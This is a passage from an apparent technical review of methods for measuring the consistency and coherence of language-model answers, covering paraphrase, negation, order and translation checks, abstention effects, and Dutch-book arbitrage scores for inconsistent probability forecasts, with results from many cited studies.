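He and colleagues also describe sets of claims in which every detail matters. Suppose a deposit is always in either the landlord's account or the agent's. Twelve claims say, month by month, whether it moved between the accounts, and a thirteenth says that it ended the year where it began. The thirteen claims are coherent only if the number of moves is even, so changing any one monthly claim makes a coherent set incoherent, or the reverse. Any twelve of the claims fit together, even when all thirteen do not.

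### What carries over to separate episodes

An obvious objection to applying this to chatbots is that a chatbot draws its answers in separate episodes independently, and independent answers always have a joint distribution, found by multiplying their probabilities. The three flatmate episodes each have two equally likely outcomes, so each of the eight combinations has a probability of 1/8. The impossibility appears only when someone treats "Ben, in the episode with Ana" and "Ben, in the episode with Cal" as one variable rather than two.

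The objection is correct, so the theory is useful only when episodes contain overlapping groups of questions or when people read the answers as claims about one world. Ana, Ben and Cal read them that way because there was only one evening and one stain.

If each episode contains a single question, the groups can't form a loop. The only possible failure is that the same question gets different answers, or the same answers at different rates, in different episodes. The landlord and the tenant have this kind of disagreement on an overlap, which can be seen without a theorem.

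A joint distribution also doesn't guarantee coherence, because it describes the policy, and coherence depends on the answers people actually receive. The table compares three chatbots.

| What the chatbot does | Do the overlaps agree? | Is there a joint distribution? | How often do people get conflicting verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "ordinary wear" to 10% of landlords and 90% of tenants | No | No | 82% of the time |
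| Blames exactly one of each pair of flatmates | Yes | No | Every time |
| Tosses a fair coin for each flatmate in each episode | Yes | Yes | 87.5% of the time |

The coin-tossing chatbot has compatible marginals but still contradicts itself most of the time. Each flatmate appears in two episodes and gets matching verdicts half the time, so all three get matching verdicts only one time in eight. Because separate episodes share no randomness, a chatbot can avoid such conflicts altogether only if its verdict on each person never varies.

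With the chatbot in the middle row, each flatmate's two verdicts conflict half the time, just as with the coin-tosser, so a tester who examined one flatmate at a time would see no difference between the two chatbots. The difference appears only across all three flatmates. With the middle-row chatbot, at least one flatmate always gets conflicting verdicts. Three times out of four exactly one does, and otherwise all three do.

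Much of the modern work on the marginal problem comes from quantum physics. Researchers have found measurements whose results cannot come from fixed values unless a value depends on what else the physicist measures at the same time. They call this contextuality. It partly resembles a chatbot answering differently depending on the rest of the prompt, but under quantum theory, some measurements can't happen together, whereas anyone can put all three flatmates into one prompt. Ideal quantum measurements also can't produce the triangle. Xu and Cabello explain that if every two such measurements can happen together, then all of them can, so the smallest quantum loop has four members, while a chatbot can contradict itself with three.

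A more important difference is that relativity ensures the overlaps agree in the standard experiments on two distant particles, because no signal can travel fast enough for one measurement to affect the statistics of the other. No such law applies to prompts. Mentioning Cal instead of Ana could easily change how often the chatbot blames Ben, and the marginals would then disagree whether or not the pairs form a loop. Vorob'ev's theorem assumes exact agreement, but a tester working with real models will probably find plain disagreement first, and rates estimated from samples will rarely match exactly even when the true rates do.

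Physicists have to justify treating measurements in two different settings as measurements of the same thing. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem at length. Testers of chatbots have the same problem in a looser form. Next to a question about Ana, "Is Ben responsible?" might naturally mean "Is it Ben and not Ana?" If so, the chatbot is answering different questions about Ben in the two episodes, and it is not at fault for giving different answers. Testers have to state in the declared relation that the question is the same, and write prompts clear enough to make that true.

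### What pairwise checks can miss

A set of answers can thus pass every pairwise check without being coherent. This cannot happen when the overlaps between groups of questions are acyclic, as they are in many natural tests. For example, if a hundred people ask the same question about a stain and each adds questions that nobody else asks, the groups share only that one question. If they agree on it, a single joint distribution fits all the groups.

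Even this guarantee covers only links that come from asking the same question twice. In the earlier example, the three answers about ordinary wear and what landlords may charge for cannot all be true. But each answers a different question, so no groups overlap and a joint distribution exists. To detect the contradiction, someone also has to specify the logical link between the answers.

When the groups do form loops, a tester has to look for the joint distribution directly. Fritz and Chaves point out that this search is a linear program, a standard calculation for finding numbers that meet a list of linear conditions. It has one unknown for each pattern of answers, so three yes-or-no questions give 8 unknowns and thirty give more than a billion. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti links the lack of a joint distribution to the guaranteed betting profits that researchers use to measure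 incoherence.

When questions have strict logical answers, a program called a solver can check whether all the answers are consistent with one another. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested models on 390 case files, each a short list of facts and rules with five to eight linked questions. Models had to say whether each statement followed from the file, contradicted it, or was left open. A solver then checked each file and its answers together. Only 56% of the sets were consistent. When the solver also identified the conflicting answers and the model revised them, the share rose to 94%.

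The models achieved this without answering "unknown" more often (it stayed at 17% to 19% of answers), and their accuracy on single questions changed little. Salla and colleagues also note that drawing several answers to each question and keeping the most common one doesn't guarantee a consistent set, because each vote concerns only one question. This is the discursive dilemma again, with a model's repeated answers in place of the graders. The 56% doesn't measure how often answers form loops, because the solver reads the case file along with the answers, and a single answer that contradicts the file fails the whole set.

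Open-ended claims are harder to check because they can't be given directly to a solver. He and colleagues use a language model as the judge and give it whole sets of claims, since checking all 435 pairs in a set of thirty wouldn't establish that the set is consistent. Their method first asks the judge whether all the claims could be true together. If not, it splits them into halves and looks for a conflict in each. A conflict may need claims from both halves, so the method includes all of one half in its checks while it narrows down the other. Once it finds a conflicting group that can't be made any smaller, it removes a claim from that group and starts again.

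In one test, the researchers built sets of 24 to 32 factual claims and planted two to six contradictions in each. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to pick out the largest coherent set in one go, it kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept. With the step-by-step search, it kept 97%. On a second collection, where conflicts were often simpler, the model did slightly better in one go (98%) than with the search (96%). Every planted contradiction in the first test was between two claims, so the test shows that a strong model can handle a long list badly even when each conflict is a simple pair, but not how often real answers clash only in groups of three or more.

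## Checking factual and moral answers against each other

He and colleagues planted their contradictions, so they knew in advance which claims would conflict. People who test working models rarely know this, so they usually have to declare relations between questions and look for answers that break them.

### Errors without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed a form of metamorphic testing for AI models whose answers no human can mark in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Their rule resembles a declared relation, but it applies to the correct answers. If questions are related in a certain way, their correct answers must be related too, whatever those answers are. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

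Their clearest case was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Even a beginner knows that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change either player's chances, and that a position is worth the same before and after the only legal move. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a test of 200,000 positions without pawns, its ratings for rotated or mirrored copies of the same board differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 cases (0.09%). Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke failures found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did.

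Fluri and colleagues asked language models to forecast quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, for five different years between 2025 and 2040. GPT-4's forecasts were badly out of order in 16% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 42%. The researchers also checked the models' probabilities, for example whether those for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. In a legal test, GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects and for altered versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

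A second legal model predicted whether court cases involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it relied on most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. All these figures are now old, but they show that the number of failures a tester finds depends heavily on where the tester looks.

For factual questions, the rate of contradiction also sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of pairs conflict, at least 10% of all the answers are wrong.

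### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing the prompt is the simplest check, and the closest to the example of the landlord and the tenant. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes sending a model several versions of a prompt from sending the same prompt several times. A tester needs to do both to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

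Free-text answers are harder to compare than choices between fixed options. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had a language model reword each of 10,000 moral questions five times, and discarded rewordings with a low automatic quality score. They collected answers from eleven models, used a further prompt to reduce each answer to a "rule of thumb" about right and wrong, and measured how similar the rules were, so that differently worded answers could count as the same advice. The best score, on a scale where higher means more consistent, was 0.681, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4. The method's weakness is that any mistake in writing the rules of thumb looks like inconsistency in the model being tested.

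Simple rewording rarely changes the moral verdicts of more recent models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five families of leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs. With so few pairs, the true rates could differ from these results by about 20 percentage points.

A much larger test gives a similar result for small edits but not for larger ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose between five verdicts, such as "self at fault" or "no one at fault". Changing a trivial detail, or adding or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance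 would produce, since the models gave a different verdict on 8.3% of disputes when given the same text again. Retelling the dispute from another point of view, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3% of verdicts.

The format of the test mattered about as much. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the researchers sent only the story and let the models reply freely, the share of replies that blamed the writer alone fell from 38% to 9%. The 9% figure is rough, because another model sorted those replies into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66% of them. Still, landlords and tenants get free-form replies, and a multiple-choice test may not predict what they will read.

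People often object that automatic rewording may change the meaning, as it did in some of Cho and colleagues' false alarms. To check for this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people read 100 of their rewrites. Both readers judged that all 100 kept the central conflict, and 94% passed all five checks. If the point-of-view rewrites were no worse than the rest, flawed rewrites could explain at most 6 of the 24 percentage points. Publishing an audit like this lets readers make that calculation, while an automatic filter like the one in *SaGE* requires them to trust that it works.

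### Negation, implication and transitivity

Other checks use questions that differ in meaning but have logically linked answers. A negation check pairs a statement with its opposite. An implication check pairs a statement with something that follows from it, and a transitivity check chains two such steps together. These checks differ in how much a pass is worth. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives each rule an informativeness score, and the scores match a simple formula:

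$$I = -\log_2(\text{share of true-or-false patterns that the rule allows})$$

| Check | Example | Patterns allowed | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a golden retriever is a mammal | 7 of 8 | 0.193 |
| Implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 3 of 4 | 0.415 |
| Negation | Exactly one of "a golden retriever is a dog" and its opposite is true | 2 of 4 | 1 |

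A model that answered at random would therefore pass 87.5% of the transitivity checks, 75% of the implication checks and half of the negation checks, so a 90% pass rate on transitivity is hardly evidence of consistency. A model that answered "false" to everything would pass every transitivity and implication check but fail every negation check.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each. They checked the questions by hand and ran the tests in April 2026. In one original, the rule is "if it is raining, the ground is wet", it is raining, and the question is whether the ground is wet. One variant restates the rule as the equivalent "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Others add one or two negations to the question or put it in the passive voice.

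| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the variant right in 98.7% of cases when the variant only changed the wording to the passive, but in 72.4% when it turned the rule around, so the model struggled more with logic than with unfamiliar wording. The second column is a strict measure, because one wrong answer among the five versions fails the whole set. It measures correctness as well as coherence, so a model that gave matching wrong answers to all five versions would score zero.

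Some of the questions are hard for anyone, such as whether it is "NOT the case that it is NOT true" that cats are mammals. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation was expressed with a prefix or the word "not". Newer models do better when the prompt specifies how to interpret negation. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on small logic programs with circular rules when given such a prompt. That task is narrower than Gu and Chen's, but the result suggests that some failures come from ambiguity rather than an inability to handle "not".

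Negation checks also work on moral questions. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave sixteen models fourteen dilemmas, including one about a repairman who cannot afford an operation for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree that he should rob it and, separately, that he should not. If a model has a settled view for or against the robbery, its two rates of agreement should add up to 100%. Across all the dilemmas, eight American commercial models agreed with 25% of the "should" statements and 66% of the "should not" statements, for a total of 91%, which is fairly close. Four small open models agreed with 24% and 23%, for a total of 47%. They rejected about three quarters of the statements whether or not the statements included the word "not".

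However, the pattern looked different when two coders read 198 of the replies. Of the 102 that the forced choice counted as favouring the action, 38% did not really favour it, most often because the model picked one option and then argued for the other. Averaged over the sixteen models, the forced choices put support for the action at about 28% with "should" and 42% with "should not". The coders' readings put it at 34% and 26%, a smaller shift in the opposite direction. The coded sample is small, and the models had to choose before giving their reasons, which may have caused some of the mismatches. Even so, a tester who recorded only the choices would have overstated how far the models' views changed.

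### Reversed order and translation

One way to test consistency is to change only the order of a prompt's parts. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) labelled two sentences "Premise" and "Hypothesis", asked whether the premise implied the hypothesis, and then swapped the sentences' positions while keeping their labels. RoBERTa-large, a leading model of that period, answered 90% of the original questions correctly but gave the same answer after the swap only 64% of the time. Five people who tried a small sample were less accurate than the model (77%) but more consistent, keeping their answer 96% of the time.

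Order still affects some recent models, particularly small ones. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested a small Gemma-4 model on ambiguous two-option dilemmas and found that reversing the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases. After the model was trained to write moral arguments that it preferred when acting as judge, that figure fell to 6.6%. However, on the two-sided conflicts from ELEPHANT, it still sided with both parties about as often (44.0%, compared with 45.3% before training), and its accuracy in picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A check of option order alone would have shown a clear improvement and missed these other results.

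In a translation check, the tester asks one question in two languages and compares the answers, usually after translating them back. Novikova and colleagues describe several such studies. Jin and colleagues (2023) found discrepancies in medical advice between languages, and Zhou and Zhang (2024) found that a model's political positions could depend on the language of the prompt. Qi and colleagues (2023) planted new facts in models and found that the facts carried over less well to languages unlike English. This suggests that a model may not have a single store of facts that it uses equally in every language.

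A failed translation check is harder to interpret than a failed order check, because the translation may be wrong or the model may have assumed a different country's law. These studies are also two or three years old, and the survey calls for much more research on languages other than English.

### Asking a model to judge its own answer

Many automated systems have a model check its own work, which is useful only if the model applies the same standards when writing and when checking. To test this, a tester might ask a model for an example of ordinary wear, and the model might describe a faint mark left by a sofa. The tester then shows the model that example in a new conversation and asks whether it is ordinary wear. If the model says no, it either gave a bad example or misjudged a good one, and the test doesn't show which.

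Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran twelve tests of this kind on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 491 concepts from fields such as medicine and finance. Some tests asked for examples or for things that were deliberately not examples. Others asked the model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer it. Because a guess is more likely to succeed on some tests than on others, they adjusted each rate of agreement for chance:

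$$\text{adjusted agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

On a yes-or-no test, where chance is 50%, 80% agreement becomes a score of 0.6. The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 on their own deliberate non-examples. On answers that were correct but had an incomplete reason, they averaged −0.08, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers then compared the scores with a catalogue of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy on medical exam questions. However, this finding rests on differences between only ten models. Within any one model, greater consistency on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it. Much of the link also depended on the test with incomplete reasons. A model that readily approves its own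 incomplete advice would look consistent on that test and also tend to leave out safety warnings, a common mistake in the catalogue. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

### Looking coherent by declining to answer

Consistency scores are easy to inflate. One of the models that Jang and colleagues tested scored 100% on a set of sentence pairs because it called every pair equivalent. A model can also avoid contradiction by not committing itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, measured this with 204 logic problems. They asked whether a conclusion $\varphi$ followed from the premises and, separately, whether its opposite $\neg\varphi$ did. If $p$ is the probability that the model says "yes", its commitment $c$ and its contradiction $v$ are

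$$c = p(\varphi) + p(\neg\varphi), \qquad v = \max(0,\; c - 1)$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the commitment is 1.5 and the contradiction is 0.5. A model that answers "no" to both questions has a commitment near zero, so its contradiction is zero even if its reasoning is bad. Two "no" answers are correct when the premises don't settle the question, as was the case in 62 of the problems. A perfect model would therefore commit on the other 142, a coverage of 70%.

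| Model | Coverage | Average contradiction | Right when committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect model | 70% | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7% | 0.025 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31% | 0.166 | 51% |
| Phi-2 | 42% | 0.195 | 57% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 79% | 0.698 | 35% |

Qwen2.5-3B gave a definite answer on only about 15 problems, and it withheld one almost as often when the premises determined the answer as when they did not. Yet it would rank first by a wide margin if models were judged on contradiction alone. These are small models, so the results show a flaw in the measure but little about how leading systems behave.

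Gu and Chen found an example in a much stronger model, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about words like "all" and "some", and it was wrong every time. The share of question sets in that category with all five answers right fell from 92% to 20%. The researchers caught this because they scored against correct answers. A test that checked only for a "yes" clashing with a "no" would have missed most of these errors. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw a milder case when they put four chosen examples in the prompt instead of training the model. Reversing the options then changed only 2.1% of verdicts, but the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5.

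Evaluations therefore need to report coverage alongside the contradiction rate, and to calculate that rate over the right set of pairs. Suppose two models are each given the same 1,000 pairs of questions. The first answers both questions in 900 pairs and contradicts itself in 45, while the second answers both in 100 pairs and contradicts itself in 5. Over all 1,000 pairs, the contradiction rates are 4.5% and 0.5%, which makes the second model look nine times better, but over the pairs each model answered, both rates are 5%. Even the 5% figure may make the second model look better than it is if it answered only the easy questions, so the fairest comparison uses the pairs that both models answered.

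The results also depend on what counts as declining to answer. A bare refusal can't contradict anything, but "A stain like this could reasonably go either way" contradicts a definite verdict given to someone else. Scoring both the refusal and the "either way" reply as "no answer" would miss that contradiction and penalise a model for being honest about a borderline case.

### When several moral answers are defensible

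If a moral question has no single right answer, a contradiction doesn't prove that either verdict is mistaken, so Fluri and colleagues' argument from error no longer applies directly. Many of the unstable verdicts seem to involve questions like this. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, rewriting the dispute changed 54% of verdicts that no one was at fault but only 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. Verdicts were also most likely to change after a rewrite in disputes where a model gave different verdicts when shown the same text twice.

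One response is to hold the moral standard fixed. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) does this by testing consistency within a single ethical school and changing only how the prompt frames the case. A utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about the repairman, but two different conclusions from the same facts are harder to justify when the model has been told to reason as a utilitarian. The tester can also allow the answer that an action is permissible but not required. Someone who holds that view can reject both "he should" and "he should not" without contradiction. Elkins and Chun's coders found that view in only one of their 198 replies, so it cannot explain the pattern there, but it might be common in milder disputes.

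These refinements don't excuse the chatbot's answers in the deposit dispute. Reasonable people may differ about a borderline stain, but the chatbot gave the landlord and the tenant each a confident verdict, with no hint that the opposite verdict was defensible. Telling both that it was a close call would have been coherent and, if the case was close, more accurate.

### Finding the wrong answer

If you know that one of two answers is wrong, but not which, you can still compare two models or decide that a model isn't ready for release. That knowledge is less useful to a tenant who has two conflicting answers and has to act on one. Taking the most common answer over several rewordings of the question helps if the errors are scattered, but not if the model makes the same mistake in most versions, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did with "Cannot be determined".

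*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) offers a possible clue. The researchers used a model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it held a claim, first on its own and then given each of the other claims it had not rejected. A belief's stability is the share of those other claims under which the model still holds it. A model might be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is less stable. The researchers compared equally strong beliefs in twelve models and three subjects. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them.

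A tester might therefore look first at the less stable of two conflicting answers, though a stable belief can still be false. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

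## Measuring incoherence in stated probabilities

Two verdicts either contradict each other or they don't, but probabilities can be inconsistent by a little or a lot. A model that gives an event and its opposite chances of 50% and 51% won't badly mislead anyone, but one that gives them 60% and 70% will. A tester therefore needs to measure the size of the mismatch for any set of linked events, not only pairs. One method, almost ninety years old, is to calculate how much money someone could win for certain by betting against the forecasts.

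### Bets that cannot lose

The model earlier forecast a 60% chance of a decision wholly in the landlord's favour and a 70% chance of one wholly in the tenant's. If those forecasts are right, a ticket that pays £1 when the landlord wins outright is worth 60p, and the same ticket on the tenant is worth 70p. If the model has to buy or sell tickets at these prices, a stranger can sell it one of each and collect £1.30. The two sides can't both win outright, so the stranger pays back at most £1 and keeps at least 30p. If the arbitrator splits the deposit, the stranger keeps the whole £1.30.

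Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. De Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite list of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution could produce all of them. If such a distribution exists, each ticket costs its average payout under that distribution, so any combination of bets has an average profit of zero and can't make a profit in every outcome. The converse, that a Dutch book exists whenever no such distribution does, follows from a calculation below.

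The second half makes the theorem valuable for testing. Andrews points out that most tests of rationality in language models check selected properties, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A model can pass several of these tests and fail one that nobody thought to try. But if there is no Dutch book against a set of answers, those answers will also pass every other test of the probability axioms, so only new questions could reveal incoherence. The check also doesn't require knowing what eventually happened, because a Dutch book makes a profit in every outcome.

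### From profit to distance

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a score. They list the events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ and divide the future into the finest outcomes $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$ that those events can tell apart. In the arbitration there are three: the landlord wins outright, the tenant does, or neither does. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $E_i$ happens in outcome $\omega_j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the stated probability of $E_i$. A stake $b_i$ on that event costs $b_i p_i$ and pays $b_i$ if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against it. The arbitrage profit is

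$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_{j}\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The minimum is the bettor's result in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the best such result that any allowed set of bets can achieve. The total stake is capped because doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit. In the arbitration, the best bets put half a unit against each side and guarantee a profit of 0.15.

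A computer can find this number with a linear program. Write $t$ for the guaranteed profit, and split each stake into a part for the event and a part against it, so that $b_i = u_i - v_i$ with both parts at least zero. The task is then to make $t$ as large as possible, subject to

$$\sum_i (u_i - v_i)(M_{ij} - p_i) \ge t \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i (u_i + v_i) \le 1$$

The same number is also a distance, which takes three steps to show. First, let $\pi$ be any probability distribution over the outcomes. An average over outcomes can't be lower than the worst outcome, so the bettor's worst result stays the same if an opponent may choose any $\pi$ instead of a single outcome. The bettor's average result is then the sum of $b_i\,[(M\pi)_i - p_i]$, where $(M\pi)_i$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives to event $E_i$. Second, the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, allows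 the maximum and minimum to change places, so the opponent can choose $\pi$ first. Third, a bettor who knows $\pi$ does best by putting the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between $\pi$'s probability and the stated one. Therefore

$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\; \max_i\; \big|(M\pi)_i - p_i\big|$$

To make the whole set of stated probabilities coherent, at least one must move by at least the arbitrage profit, and none needs to move by more. In the arbitration, lowering both forecasts by 15 points gives 45% and 55%. If both moved by less than 15 points, the total would stay above 100%. The formula also proves the remaining half of de Finetti's theorem. If nobody can guarantee a profit, no probability needs to move, so some distribution gives exactly the stated probabilities.

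Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the measure with forecasts of a stock's daily return, counted in units of its recent standard deviation. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to the combined range from −1 to 1. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either part, the bettor collects a third and owes a third. If it falls outside both, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 0.011 in every case. The forecasts become consistent if both parts are raised by that amount, about 1.1 percentage points, and the combined range is lowered by the same amount.

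*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) presented an earlier version of the idea, using a different imaginary market where the price moves as people trade, in a way that makes mistakes near 0% and 100% expensive. Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite 50% and 60%, or 89% and 1%. Both totals miss 100% by ten points, and the linear program scores both at 0.05. The older measure gives about 0.010 to the first pair and 0.057 to the second, because it treats the difference between 1% and 11% as larger than that between 50% and 60%. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model was scored on this older scale. The older measure applies to one small group of linked questions at a time, whereas the linear program takes all the answers together.

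Adding events to a set can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both models answered the same questions.

### How incoherent the forecasts are

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists several clear examples of incoherence from separate chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass region by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75% by then. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.025 per unit staked on the first pair and 0.10 on the second. These examples don't show how common or large the problem is, so Andrews and Sarkar designed an experiment to measure it.

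The researchers picked 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each. The prompt showed a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked for the probability of one event on the next trading day. They divided possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session with no access to the others, as happens when different users ask related questions.

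| Model | Average arbitrage profit | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of 15 | 0.0021 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent | 0.1994 | 20 |

The most coherent model's answers still allowed a profit of at least 0.001, twenty times more than rounding could produce, on 48 of the 100 stock-days. At the other end, making Mistral's 14 answers coherent meant moving some of them by about 20 percentage points on average. The 15 models varied much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. This is partly because nobody can predict daily returns well, which leaves little room for models to differ in accuracy, although a model can still give coherent probabilities for those returns.

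Links between events add to the incoherence. One experiment compared sets of eight questions about two stocks, with four questions about one stock alone and four about both stocks together. In some sets, the four joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events. In others, they were spread out and did not. The profit was about 0.001 higher in the tightly linked sets, a difference equal to half of GPT-OSS-120B's score in the main experiment.

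Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a subtler link on newer models. Suppose the arbitrator's decision depends mainly on whether the stain was there before the tenant moved in. A model gives that a 40% chance, and gives the tenant a 90% chance of winning if it was and 30% if it wasn't. The tenant's overall chance must then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 54%. If the model says 70% when asked directly, it has broken the law of total probability, which can be written as

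$$P(A) = P(B_1)\,P(A \mid B_1) + \dots + P(B_k)\,P(A \mid B_k)$$

Here $A$ is the event of interest and $B_1, \dots, B_k$ are the possible states of the unknown fact. In one of Potash's items, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their track records which sources are careful and which are careless. Potash asked in separate calls for the chance of closure, the chance that one source was careful, and the chance of closure if that source was careful and if it was careless.

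The gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other numbers averaged about 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but was several times larger for some of the other five models. All seven were close to coherent on the simpler invented problems when the prompt stated every number. Gaps were generally larger when the prompt described the evidence only in words. They were also larger on items built from several linked claims, where some models had sizeable gaps even with every number given. The models did much better on a simpler check: their probabilities for the states of the unknown fact usually added up to about 100%. By contrast, in the forecasts that Yuan and colleagues collected, GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed 100% by 22 points. GPT-5.1 differs in age from the models Potash tested, but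 the tasks also differ. Potash's prompts contain all the relevant evidence, whereas a model forecasting the news has to select the evidence itself and may select differently each time.

### Answering in isolation

Asking the questions separately is one cause of the incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became nearly coherent. Its arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, and rounding could account for most of what was left. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. Asking about two events with no such simple relation made the model less coherent than asking about one, so the improvement apparently comes from the visible relation between questions, not just from having more of them in the prompt. The researchers tested this on only one model, and few users would ask 14 questions at once.

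Isolation matters differently when developers divide one task among several models. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, works out when this is safe. Suppose one component estimates the probability that the landlord will win outright, and another estimates the probability that the tenant will. Any number from 0 to 1 is coherent for either component alone, so together they can produce any point in a square. The pair is coherent in only half of that square, the triangle where the two numbers add up to at most 1.

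Kotawala's theorem covers systems that take each answer unchanged from one component. In such a system, coherent components guarantee a coherent whole if and only if the two regions are identical, meaning that no relation between components rules out any answers they could give separately. If the regions are identical, the guarantee is immediate. If they differ, some point, such as 60% and 70%, lies in the larger region but outside the smaller one. When each component gives its share of that point, each is coherent but the whole is not. Vorob'ev's theorem concerned answers to shared questions, but here the components can contradict each other without sharing any.

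The theorem shows that clashes are possible but not how often they happen. To measure that, Kotawala took forecasts from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on 469 sets of linked questions. He first adjusted each model's forecasts to make them coherent within every set. He then built four combined forecasts per set, 1,876 in total, drawing the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model. Any incoherence in the combined forecasts had to come from the mixing.

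| Relation between the questions | Combined forecasts that were incoherent |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
| An event and its opposite | 66% |
| "A or B" with A and B | 43% |
| "A and B" with A and B | 33% |

The 66% understates how often different models' answers were incoherent, because it includes pairs in which one model answered both questions. With four models, that happens about a quarter of the time, and those pairs are always coherent. When different models answered, nearly nine pairs in ten were incoherent.

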